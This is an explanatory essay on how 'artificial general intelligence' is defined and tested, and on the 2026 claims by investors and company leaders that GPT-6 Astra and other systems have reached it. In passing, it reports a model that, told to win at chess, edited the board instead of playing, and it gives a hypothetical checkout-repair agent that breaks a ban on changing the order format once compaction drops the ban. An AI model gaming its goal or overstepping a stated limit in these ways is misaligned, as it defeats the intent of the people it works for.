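# Functional AGI: definitions, tests and the dispute over whether it has arrived

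## What "artificial general intelligence" and "functional" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI whose abilities are both broad and strong, usually in comparison with a human's. Researchers have never agreed on a single definition. Since January 2026, some investors, company leaders and researchers have made arrival claims, which are statements that AGI, under some definition, already exists. Others disagree after looking at the same systems.

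For example, the AI company OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). OpenAI did not officially use the label (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). ARC Prize, an organisation that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzle games, praised the model's progress but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI" (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Ben Goertzel, the researcher who did most to spread the term, said after trying Astra that it lacked a creative spark. In the same article, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argued that AGI had arrived years earlier, with the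 first large language models.

These people had much the same information about Astra. Some of their disagreement is about facts, but a good deal of it is about what the words mean. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that Brockman offered no definition, test or threshold of evidence for AGI.

### Where the term came from

The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper about war, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, feared that self-replicating factories and automated armies would push rival states into a runaway arms race. He argued that people had always limited arms production, because they tire, make mistakes and resist senseless wars, and that AGI would remove that limit. He defined AGI as systems at least roughly as complex and as fast as the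 human brain, able to gain general knowledge and reason with it, and usable in place of human intelligence in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". Later retellings often leave out "industrial or military", which makes the definition sound more abstract than it was. Gubrud was thinking of mines, factories, aircraft and battle plans. He added that such systems need not copy the brain or be "conscious".

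Few people noticed the paper, and the term was later coined again. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI projects around 2002, under the provisional title "Real AI". In MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), he explained that he found the title too provocative because narrow AI, meaning a system for one kind of task, is also real AI. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love the term and conceded that no real system will ever be totally general, but he liked the echo of the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

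In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) gave that name to research aimed explicitly at engineering general intelligence in the short term. They described AGI as AI with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied complex problems in varied contexts and learn to solve problems unknown to it at its creation. Kahn (2026) observes in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* that this left open what a "reasonable degree" was and which problems counted. Their definition also set a different standard from Gubrud's 1997 definition. A system that could do any job in a factory or a military headquarters with the knowledge its makers gave it, but could not learn to solve a new kind of problem, would come close to meeting Gubrud's definition but would fail theirs.

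Companies then adopted AGI as a goal. Legg founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, and according to Kahn, he put "artificial general intelligence" on the front page of its first business plan. OpenAI made AGI its mission in 2015. Its 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which changed the comparison from problems in general to paid work.

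Many people have come to use "AGI" for AI that is far better than humans. In Musser's article, Agüera y Arcas objects that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but could be asked for almost anything. Someone who cares mainly about breadth may therefore date the arrival of AGI years earlier than someone who also expects expert performance.

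### Turing's test and Searle's room

The British mathematician Alan Turing met a similar difficulty with the word "think". Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with the question "Can machines think?" and saw that answering it required definitions. He considered it absurd to take them from ordinary usage, because that would turn the question into an opinion poll. He replaced the question with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and the new question is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Typing hides the players' voices and appearance, so the interrogator can judge them only by what they say.

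Turing took seriously the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He replied only that if a machine can play the game well, the objection need not trouble anyone. Success in the game is therefore stronger evidence than failure, since an able machine might be poor at passing for human. The game also measures resemblance to a person, which is not always the same as ability. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the player takes about thirty seconds to add two numbers and gets the answer wrong by a hundred. A machine that gave the right sum at once would be better at arithmetic but would reveal that it was a machine.

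Conversation has also proved to test only a narrow range of human ability. Kahn recalls that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman passed a live Turing test competition in 2014 even though it lacked most human cognitive skills. Modern tests of AGI mostly don't require a machine to pass as human, but they keep Turing's main idea, which was to replace the question of what a machine is with the question of what it can do.

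The philosopher John Searle argued that answering the second question cannot settle the first. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) distinguished two views of AI. "Weak AI" treats the computer as a powerful tool for studying the mind, which Searle accepted. "Strong AI" is the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands and has other mental states. The term still causes confusion because the futurist Ray Kurzweil used it for roughly what others call AGI. Goertzel avoided the term partly because of Searle's meaning.

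Searle argued against strong AI with a thought experiment called the Chinese room. He imagines himself locked in a room with sheets of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese and identifies the symbols only by their shapes, but the rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to those he receives. People outside regard the incoming sheets as stories and questions, and his sheets as answers. Suppose the rules are so good that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's, and that he also answers questions in English about English stories. Both sets of answers look equally good to the people outside, but he understands only the English. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

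One reply is that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese, even though the man does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese. Some defenders of the reply say that a second system within the man understands it. Searle thought this assumes the point in dispute, because the only reason to believe in the second system is that the answers are good, and his example was meant to show that good answers are not enough to show understanding.

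Searle stipulated that the Chinese room's answers were as good as a native speaker's, but denied that anything about understanding followed from this. His argument therefore does not count against the existence of AGI if AGI is defined by what a system can do. People who disagree about the argument can agree that an agent does the work and still disagree about whether it has a mind. They can also leave open whether it is conscious, in the sense of having experiences.

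The separation is not always clear. "Self-understanding" in the 2007 definition could mean inner awareness or the ability of a system to predict correctly which tasks it will fail, and only the second is easy to test.

### Three uses of "functional"

In philosophy, functionalism is the theory that a mental state, such as a belief or a pain, is defined by its role, which consists of what causes it, how it interacts with other mental states, and what behaviour it leads to. The material doesn't matter, as long as it can play that role. Teaching notes on Searle in the MIT Open Learning Library describe a computational version, in which the right program produces a mind in any substance that can run it. Someone who applies functionalism to a machine is therefore making a claim about its mind.

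A functional definition of AGI applies the label according to what a system can do, regardless of its mechanism or whether it is conscious. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, uses this approach. It lists ten mental faculties, including attention, memory and reasoning, but assesses what a system accomplishes in each, not how it does so.

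Investors use "functional" in a third sense, to mean roughly what a system is good for. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital declares in its essay *2026* that AGI is here. It contrasts its "functional" definition with a technical one and looks to real-world impact.

A program that keeps a company's accounts perfectly but can do nothing else can be judged differently under each of these meanings. It would satisfy the investor, because companies would pay for it, but it is too narrow to be AGI under a capability-based definition. To decide whether it believes anything about the accounts, a functionalist would want to know how its internal states are organised, which sales figures would not show.

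### How a language model becomes an agent

Many of the 2026 claims that AGI has arrived concern agents. An agent is a language model that takes actions with tools over many steps, using the results of each action to choose the next one. Sequoia Capital traces this ability to three ingredients that developers added one after another.

The first is training on text. Developers give a model huge numbers of passages and adjust its internal settings so that it gets better at predicting the next word. Good predictions require a good deal of information about the world as well as grammar. To complete "she left the ice cream in the sun, and an hour later it had", a model needs the information that ice cream melts in the heat. Developers call this stage pre-training, and it supplied the knowledge behind ChatGPT in 2022.

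Reasoning at the time of use came next, with OpenAI's o1 model in late 2024. Before answering, such a model generates intermediate steps, in which it can break a problem into parts or try another approach. It can also use more computation on harder problems.

The third ingredient is a loop. A language model only produces output such as text, so it needs other software to open a file or run a program. This software, called a harness, gives the model tools, stores its notes and manages its input at each step. The harness sends the model the task, a list of tools and a record of the work so far. The model outputs an action, such as a request to read a file. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The loop repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the harness stops it. Developers can improve the loop by training the model to stay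 on task for longer, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, or by designing the harness to make up for the model's known weaknesses.

Suppose a shop asks an agent to repair its checkout program, which charges the wrong total when a customer uses a discount code. The shop also tells the agent not to change the format of the saved orders. The agent runs the program's tests, and two fail. It opens the pricing file, sees that the program takes off the discount after adding tax instead of before, swaps the two steps and runs the tests again. Both now pass, but a refund test that passed before now fails because the refund code relied on the old sequence of steps. The agent has to read that code and revise its plan.

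Every file and test result goes into the record, but a model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window. If the window holds 100,000 words and each step adds 2,000, the record fills it after fifty steps. The harness can then use compaction, shortening the record of earlier work so that the agent can continue. In the shop's case, fifty steps might shrink to a few lines covering the cause of the error, the change to the pricing file, the refund code still to repair, and the ban on changing the order format. If the summary omits the ban, the agent may well repair the refunds by changing the format, and nothing in its context window will show that this is wrong.

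Models can also carry work forward without compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra in two main harnesses. In the first, the model selected which notes to keep as it played; a typical note recorded the turn and the player's position and direction. The second preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and used compaction when the conversation grew long. ARC Prize reports the results separately because the first harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the second lets a model use the features its developer built for it.

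When a model runs inside a harness of tools and other software, it is hard to say how intelligent the model itself is. Burnell and colleagues compare crediting the model with what its tools add to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They still favour testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often do not disclose how the parts work and because a test of the bare model would not represent what people use. A claim about an agent should therefore name the harness as well as the model.

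The checkout repair involves three capacities that can be tested in any agent. The first is planning over long tasks, which means choosing steps that depend on one another, putting them in a workable order and reordering them when a result upsets the plan. The second is retention, which means keeping important information, such as the shop's condition about the order format, after the original text has left the context window. The third is continual learning, a more demanding kind of retention in which the agent improves lastingly from experience after training and carries that improvement from one task to the next. Compaction changes the record but not the model, so if the same shop reports a similar fault next month, the agent starts without the benefit of the first repair unless the harness has saved some notes.

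The remaining capacity is self-correction, which means finding and fixing one's own mistake during a task without a person pointing it out. The agent in the example had help, because the refund test exposed the damage. An agent that drafts a contract or plans a budget may have no such test, and then has to notice the mistake some other way.

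## What investors and company leaders say has been reached

In 2026 the investor Marc Andreessen told the podcaster Joe Rogan that AI had reached AGI about three months earlier. According to TechRadar's *‘We crossed that about 3 months ago’*, he meant models like GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.0. He called them "as smart as a person", a claim that nobody can test in that form.

A claim that AGI has arrived can be tested only if the speaker specifies the system (including its harness), what it can do, how often it succeeds, over what range of tasks, and which people it is being compared with. Andreessen specified only the models. A testable version might be that GPT-5.5, in a named harness with a web browser and without help, completes 80 of 100 office tasks drawn at random from twenty occupations to the standard of someone with two years in the job. If an evaluator ran the tasks and the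 system completed only 55, the claim would be false.

Each detail can change the answer. A manager who reads every draft can use an agent that succeeds four times in five, but a payroll department can't. An agent that repairs software well may be poor at scheduling. "A person" could mean a randomly chosen adult or the best specialist in a field.

### Sequoia: "the ability to figure things out"

In an essay published by Sequoia Capital in January 2026, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang recall asking leading researchers how they defined AGI. The researchers replied that each of them had a definition, but that they would know AGI when they saw it. Grady and Huang define AGI as "the ability to figure things out".

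They compare AGI to a capable employee who knows some things, reasons about them and keeps trying until something works. Pre-training is meant to supply the knowledge, reasoning at the time of use the ability to reason, and the agent's loop the persistence. In their account, the loop became good enough only in the weeks before they wrote, with Claude Code and other coding agents, which is why they made the claim in January 2026 and not a year earlier. They don't specify how much an agent has to figure out, which could range from how to open a gate, as a dog can, to a mathematician's proof.

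Their main example is a founder who asks an agent to find a head of developer relations, someone who can earn the respect of senior engineers and enjoys being on Twitter. The agent searches LinkedIn for people with the right job titles at competing companies. It finds hundreds, but can tell little from their titles about who is good at the work. It turns to YouTube, finds more than fifty conference speakers and keeps those whose talks drew a strong response. Then it checks their Twitter accounts and drops the half who are inactive or only repost their employer's articles.

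About a dozen people remain. The agent narrows the list to three who have begun to post less, reasoning that they may have lost interest in their jobs. One has just announced a new role and another runs a company that has just raised money. The third works for a company that recently laid off marketing staff, and the agent drafts an email to her. The whole search takes 31 minutes.

The agent in this story plans, and it changes course when job titles prove uninformative. But Grady and Sonya Huang do not name the agent, or report whether the woman replied, wanted to move or would have been good at the job. She was posting less, but it is a guess that she wanted to leave. She may have just been busy, and only her answer could confirm the guess. They also give no success rate, so this could be the one good result from ten similar searches.

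A recruiting firm could measure the same ability. It could give a named agent 100 real requests, with an hour for each, and give the same requests to experienced recruiters. The founders would then interview the candidates without knowing whether the agent or a recruiter had found them. If they wanted to hire from the agent's lists only half as often as from the recruiters' lists, the claim of parity would be false for recruiting.

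Grady and Sonya Huang admit that agents still make things up, lose context and sometimes go confidently in the wrong direction, though the two investors consider these failures "increasingly fixable". They estimate that agents can probably work reliably for about 30 minutes. Earlier in the essay, however, they write that agents can do what generally intelligent people do, which is to work alone for hours while making and fixing mistakes. Both statements can be true if agents sometimes work for hours but are reliable for only half an hour. In that case the announcement describes agents at their best, while employers need to know the lower figure. Grady and Sonya Huang expect the gap to close, based on a trend that they project will reach day-long tasks by 2028.

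They also propose testing whether you can hire an agent, an idea they credit to another investor, Sarah Guo. They write that this will be possible "soon", and then that you can already "hire" (their quotation marks) GPT-5.2, Claude, Grok or Gemini. Their other examples include products from eight companies. Harvey's agents work as junior lawyers, XBOW as a security tester, and Juicebox as a recruiter. These products are useful, but each does one kind of job. Evidence of generality would be a single system that could do both legal work and recruiting, or a job that nobody had prepared it for.

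Employers also expect the people they hire to work without constant supervision. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a small trial by Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, who asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. The model finished the job, but only with Halperin "babysitting it for three hours". It would still pass a test that checked only whether the playlists were transferred.

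Sequoia returned to the subject on 20 April 2026 at AI Ascent, its annual meeting of founders and researchers, and published an account of the day in May. In *Sequoia's 'This is AGI' talk, distilled*, Hunter G summarises the new wording as saying that AGI is here if you can send an agent to do a job and it recovers from failure and persists until the job is done. This is easier to test than "figuring things out", because an evaluator can disable a tool halfway through a task and see whether the agent finds another way. The new wording still doesn't specify how often the agent must succeed or at which jobs, and persistence is a fault when an agent has misunderstood its instructions.

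In January the ingredients were knowledge, reasoning and iteration, but by April Sonya Huang was listing models, tools and harnesses, according to Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026*. The new list names parts of a product, so some of the credit for AGI moves from the model to the software around it. At the same event Grady advised founders to exploit the gap between what models can do and what the largest American companies have put to use. If he is right about that gap, usage figures are a poor guide to what models can do.

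### NFX: when people stop checking

Pete Flint, a general partner at the venture firm NFX, defines AGI by how people use it. In NFX's *Functional AGI is Already Here*, he writes that it arrives when "people stop auditing the intelligence and start relying on it". He compares this with opening Google Maps instead of asking for directions. He believes AI has already become the default for most people, on most tasks and most days.

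Flint supports this with examples of earlier changes in people's habits. The share of American adults using the internet rose from 23% in 1996 to 41% in 1998, the year Google entered the market, so Google did not have to teach people to look things up online. Travel websites had existed since the mid-1990s, but customers took longer to prefer them, and the number of US travel agents fell from 124,000 in 2000 to 65,000 in 2012. Such figures are useful to investors, because a start-up can fail by launching before its customers are ready, but they do not measure how well AI performs any task. Flint also offers no survey to support his statement about most people and most tasks.

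His definition measures trust, which can rise without any rise in ability. Kahn recalls Eliza, a chatbot developed at MIT in the mid-1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. It mostly followed fixed rules, and replies such as "Tell me more" masked how poorly it handled language. Some users still believed it understood them.

Suppose an accounts department uses an agent that enters one invoice in fifty wrongly. In March the clerks check every entry. By June they are busy and have grown used to the agent, so they stop checking. Under Flint's definition, AGI has now arrived in that office, although the agent makes as many mistakes as before. In September an auditor finds the errors and the clerks start checking again, so by the same definition the office no longer has AGI. Between June and September nobody in the office knows the error rate, because they had relied on the checks to measure it.

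Users' trust is better evidence of a system's ability when they find out about its mistakes. A passenger in a driverless taxi will notice if it goes to the wrong address, so repeat custom is some evidence that it drives well. Someone who relies on a fluent summary of a contract may never learn that it left out a clause.

### Forrester's criteria and an investor who disagrees

In August 2025, a year before Astra's release, the research and advisory firm Forrester defined AGI as software that can pursue goals in many domains on its own, pick up new skills, work with people and other machines, and make the software tools it needs. It expected AGI to come in stages: competent, independent, strategic and perhaps superintelligent. It forecast the competent stage for between 2026 and 2030. A competent system would work effectively within a specific domain under close supervision and carry out related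 tasks over days. It would identify gaps in its knowledge but not reliably fill them, and it would refine its actions using memory and self-critique.

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* applied these criteria in September 2026. The report gave Astra a clear pass on tool-building because it had written its own Python libraries while playing ARC Prize's unfamiliar games. It gave Astra a bare pass on learning. Astra improved during a session but lost what it had learned when the run ended. It also needed OpenAI's own harness to score 99.9% on the games, compared with 62.7% in ARC Prize's harness. Collaboration was the weakest area. Current models can ask questions to clarify a goal, though not reliably, but they do not adapt to a colleague's preferences over months.

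Forrester published its criteria too early to have fitted them to Astra. Its scoring is less convincing, because most of the evidence comes from one set of puzzle games and the analysts report no result for carrying out related tasks over days. Forrester's definition of AGI also requires a system to act on its own across domains, while its first stage, "competent", requires a system to manage only one domain under close supervision. Someone who considers breadth essential to AGI could therefore accept every score and still refuse to call Astra AGI.

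Some investors reject the claim that AGI has arrived. In VC Unfiltered, the newsletter of the venture firm 1752vc, the writer denies that AGI is near, arguing that current systems lack lasting memory, an understanding of what counts as a good result, a working model of cause and effect, and the ability to learn on the job. One model, told to win at chess, edited the board instead of playing better. The claim about learning is the easiest to check, since a user can correct a mistake and see whether the model repeats it later that day. The writer does not count stored notes as memory and compares them to a filing cabinet.

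The newsletter's writer agrees that models are useful and improving quickly, but distinguishes usefulness from generality. The writer and Forrester's analysts both observe that a system loses what it learns in a session once the session ends. Forrester treats this as a limitation of early AGI, while the writer considers it a reason not to call the systems AGI.

### Jensen Huang's claims

In March 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made his first widely reported claim of the year that AGI had been achieved. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Fridman proposed that AGI would be a system able to start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. It would have to innovate, find customers, sell to them and manage a team of agents and humans. Fridman asked whether this was five, ten, fifteen or twenty years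 away. "I think it's now," Huang replied. "I think we've achieved AGI."

Fridman then asked whether an AI system could run such a company, and Huang said it was "possible". He pointed out that Fridman had said a billion dollars but not "forever". Huang suggested that an agent might create a simple app that a few billion people paid 50 cents each to use before it went out of business. He said many early internet websites were no more sophisticated than what an agent could now produce, and that he could not have predicted their success either.

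Huang had thus dropped most of Fridman's test and counted a single lucky success as a pass. If each attempt by an agent has one chance in 100,000 of producing a billion-dollar company, and people make 100,000 attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or about 63%. The agents would probably pass as a group even though each one would almost certainly fail. Huang gave 100,000 such agents a "zero percent" chance of building Nvidia.

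His answer also moved from what might happen to what had been achieved. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg in September that the test remains hypothetical until an agent, or one person with an AI model, builds a billion-dollar business. Even such a business would show only part of what AGI usually means. Kahn notes that most definitions refer to a vast range of human cognitive skills, some of which a founder may never need.

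On an earnings call in August, Huang called the AGI milestone senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks (TechSpot, 2026). "General" intelligence limited to certain tasks is hard to distinguish from narrow AI. On 6 September, he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and congratulated OpenAI on Astra. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he was replying to Chase Lochmiller, the head of the data-centre builder Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, the birthplace of AGI. Crusoe built OpenAI's campus there.

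This time Huang named a system but gave no definition, as the AI critic Gary Marcus pointed out within hours. He also did not mention the billion-dollar company. The post specifies no ability or standard, so only the number of chips can be tested.

### OpenAI and the "AGI era"

Greg Brockman was more guarded when he presented Astra to reporters on 3 September. He told them he had once expected AGI to come in one big moment, but it had come in bits and pieces. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, he thought it "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun, and reasonable to call Astra the first AGI model. The Washington Post reported that he also said "I think we're there". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes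 this reply as a sign that AGI has become a marketing term. In the spring, in Big Technology's interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he had still described AGI as something text models were heading towards.

Greg Brockman could have used more than one OpenAI definition of AGI. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) gives the company's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI's 2018 charter compares systems with humans at paid work. A model that does better than people on difficult exams but worse at most jobs could meet the first standard and fail the second. The charter's standard at least shows what evidence to collect. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes that one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work was missing from the launch.

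Brockman also predicted, in remarks quoted by Gizmodo, that in a couple of years people will look back and date the creation of AGI to around the time he was speaking. His colleague Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, had expressed a similar view a month earlier in *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026). He believes society may already have entered an AGI era without fully recognising it, because people have adapted to abilities that would have seemed unimaginable a few years ago.

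This answers the objection that everyone would have noticed if AGI had arrived. People do get used to things, but the public would be just as calm if AGI had not arrived, so its calm supports neither side. A prediction about how people will look back also can't be checked now, unless the speaker says what those people will have seen an AI do.

Other OpenAI leaders gave different answers at about the same time. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told *TIME* that the company was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said OpenAI was 80% of the way there. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article from a Chinese business site, counts three answers from three executives in ten days. The executives had access to the same systems, but none of their remarks included a standard for AGI, so it is impossible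 to say what Chen's 80% is a percentage of. According to Windows Central, Altman had earlier acknowledged on a podcast that "we never defined" AGI.

### What the speakers stand to gain

Sequoia makes money when the start-ups it backs succeed. Its essay is for founders and ends with advice on building and selling agents. Grady and Sonya Huang do not say which of the eight companies they list are Sequoia investments. The front page of Sequoia's website promoted podcasts about two of the eight, Harvey and the chip-design company Ricursive, alongside the essay.

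Those on the other side have interests too. *VC Unfiltered*, a newsletter from a firm that backs AI start-ups, says that models are becoming interchangeable and that the lasting profits lie in the software built on top of them, which is what small start-ups usually work on. Forrester closes its article by inviting clients to book a session on what AGI means for their plans.

Nvidia's financial interest is much larger. It invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026 and holds $99 billion in shares of its own customers, according to The Next Web. Huang's post also mentioned 400,000 more chips "coming online next", sales that Nvidia has yet to book. Nvidia's share price fell by about 2% on the first trading day after the post, so he had no visible gain that day. The company's income depends more on whether its customers keep believing that larger chip purchases will pay off.

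OpenAI had a more unusual interest, because for years its contract with Microsoft attached legal consequences to the word "AGI". When Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, it gained commercial rights to OpenAI's technology up to AGI but not beyond. OpenAI's non-profit board would decide when AGI had been reached. The charter's definition was too loose to settle a dispute over those rights, and the companies later added a financial one. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report by The Information that, under the 2023 agreement, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the charter's standard, so both conditions would apply.

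Profit is a poor measure of general intelligence because it also depends on prices, competitors and the cost of computing. A narrow system might meet the financial condition if it sold advertising very well. A brilliant system would never meet it if its owner gave it away. OpenAI was far from the threshold. Kahn reports that the company told investors it had $13 billion in revenue in 2025, used up $8 billion in cash, and did not expect to break even until 2030.

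The companies changed the procedure in October 2025. Under the new terms (Microsoft, 2025), an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft, which now held about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company, kept its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI. But OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue only until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from a verified declaration at Microsoft's expense.

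A further agreement on 27 April 2026 removed that incentive. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder reports the same. In September, Brockman told reporters that the term "AGI" was no longer tied to a contractual trigger.

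By then OpenAI could no longer save money under the contract by declaring AGI, which removes one reason to suspect its president's remarks, although the company still had a new model to sell. The change also means that a formal declaration no longer goes to the expert panel, and OpenAI's president can announce an AGI era without having to satisfy anyone.

None of these interests shows that a claim is false, but a claim is weak evidence when someone has a reason to make it whether or not it is true. As an invented example, suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that Astra meets some agreed standard. If a chip seller would announce success 90% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it was false, the announcement should raise the reader's estimate only to about 27%. If someone with nothing to gain would announce it 90% of the time when it was true and 5% of the time when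 it was false, the announcement should raise the estimate to about 82%.

By the same reasoning, statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. Sequoia weakened its own pitch by admitting that agents work reliably for only half an hour. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay arguing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Huang, who sells the chips that agents run on, volunteered that 100,000 agents could not have built his company.

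## How the definitions differ and how to choose among them

Most of the people who announced AGI in 2026 gave no standard for it, though researchers have published many. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts definitions by their unit of achievement, meaning what a system gets credit for. Some give credit for doing tasks well, others for replacing paid labour, matching a person's range of mental abilities, or learning quickly. Nobody can convert a score under one of these kinds of definition into a score under another.

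Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, writes a claim of AGI as AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B). This means that agent A is general relative to a set of tasks T, a distribution μ that fixes how often each task comes up, a measure of performance Π, and a budget B of time, computing power and tools. Majumdar argues that a claim that leaves out any of these four is undefined rather than false.

The mix of tasks is the easiest of these to overlook. An office agent that handles every written request correctly but fails every phone call would just meet a 90% pass mark if calls made up 10% of the work. If calls rose to 11%, the same agent would fail. Majumdar proves a general version of this, and also proves that no computer program could certify AGI correctly in every case. Testing is still useful despite the second result. Similar theorems rule out a perfect checker for almost any property of what programs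 do, yet engineers learn a great deal by testing programs on samples.

### Performance across many tasks

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposed a scale called Levels of AGI. Its eight authors, all at Google DeepMind, include Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI to Goertzel. The scale rates a system on performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and on generality, meaning how many tasks it does that well.

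An Emerging AGI performs about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A Competent AGI reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, an Expert AGI the 90th, and a Virtuoso AGI the 99th. Superintelligence, the highest level, outperforms everyone. The tasks exclude physical work and include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.

The percentiles refer to people who have the relevant skill. A system's English prose, for example, is compared only with that of literate adults fluent in English. This makes the Competent level harder to reach than it sounds. Nobody is at once an average accountant, translator, patent lawyer and chess player, so a Competent AGI would have a wider range of skills than any human.

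Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, not how it does it, so it does not have to think as people do or be conscious to count as AGI. Their reason is partly practical, since scientists have no agreed way to tell whether a machine is conscious.

The scale also helps explain why informed people give such different dates for AGI. In 2023 Agüera y Arcas co-wrote an argument that leading language models of the time, such as GPT-4, were already AGI, and Morris and colleagues place that view at the Emerging level. Many older definitions fit the Competent level, and the definition in OpenAI's charter is closest to Virtuoso. Two people could therefore agree on a system's rating and still disagree about whether to call it AGI. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging, but those models are now three years old.

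The main weakness is that Morris and colleagues do not list the tasks or specify what share of them a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but probably below 100%. But they also write that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system cannot is enough to show that the system has not reached a level. These rules can conflict. An agent that passes 97 out of 100 tasks but cannot follow the plot of a film might qualify under the first rule but would fail under the second.

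"Levels of AGI" rates autonomy on a separate scale, from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that works alone. In 2023 the paper predicted that full autonomy would probably become practical only with a Virtuoso AGI or better. Companies now sell agents without first showing that they perform at that level, so an agent's autonomy doesn't indicate its performance rating.

### Paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter says an AGI must be highly autonomous and "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but an evaluator has to decide how to measure "most". If a system outperforms people in 60 of an economy's 100 occupations, and those 60 employ 40% of workers and pay 30% of wages, it meets the threshold when measured by number of occupations but not by jobs or wages.

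"Outperform" is just as ambiguous, because it could refer to quality, speed or cost. A system that translates slightly worse than a person at a hundredth of the price may win most of the translation work. Aguilera Briones points out that a system can displace workers because of cost and scale, which have nothing to do with matching human thought.

It is also unclear whether the definition covers physical work. The wording does not exclude plumbing or nursing, but Morris and colleagues note that OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, which suggests to them that the company did not have such work in mind. They add that some abilities associated with intelligence, such as emotional understanding, may have no clear market value. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* avoids these problems with a looser phrase, "generally smarter than humans", which does not mention work. It also leaves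 out autonomy.

OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. Whether that condition holds depends heavily on how one reads "most economically valuable work" in the charter's definition of AGI. In 2026, Sam Altman published new company principles, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes as increasingly about the present and not just a future AGI.

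### A profile of mental abilities

Psychologists have spent more than a century giving people varied mental tests and studying which scores rise and fall together. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the framework behind most modern IQ tests, summarises the results as a set of broad abilities, each made up of narrower ones. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory to define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and level of its mental abilities. It tests ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

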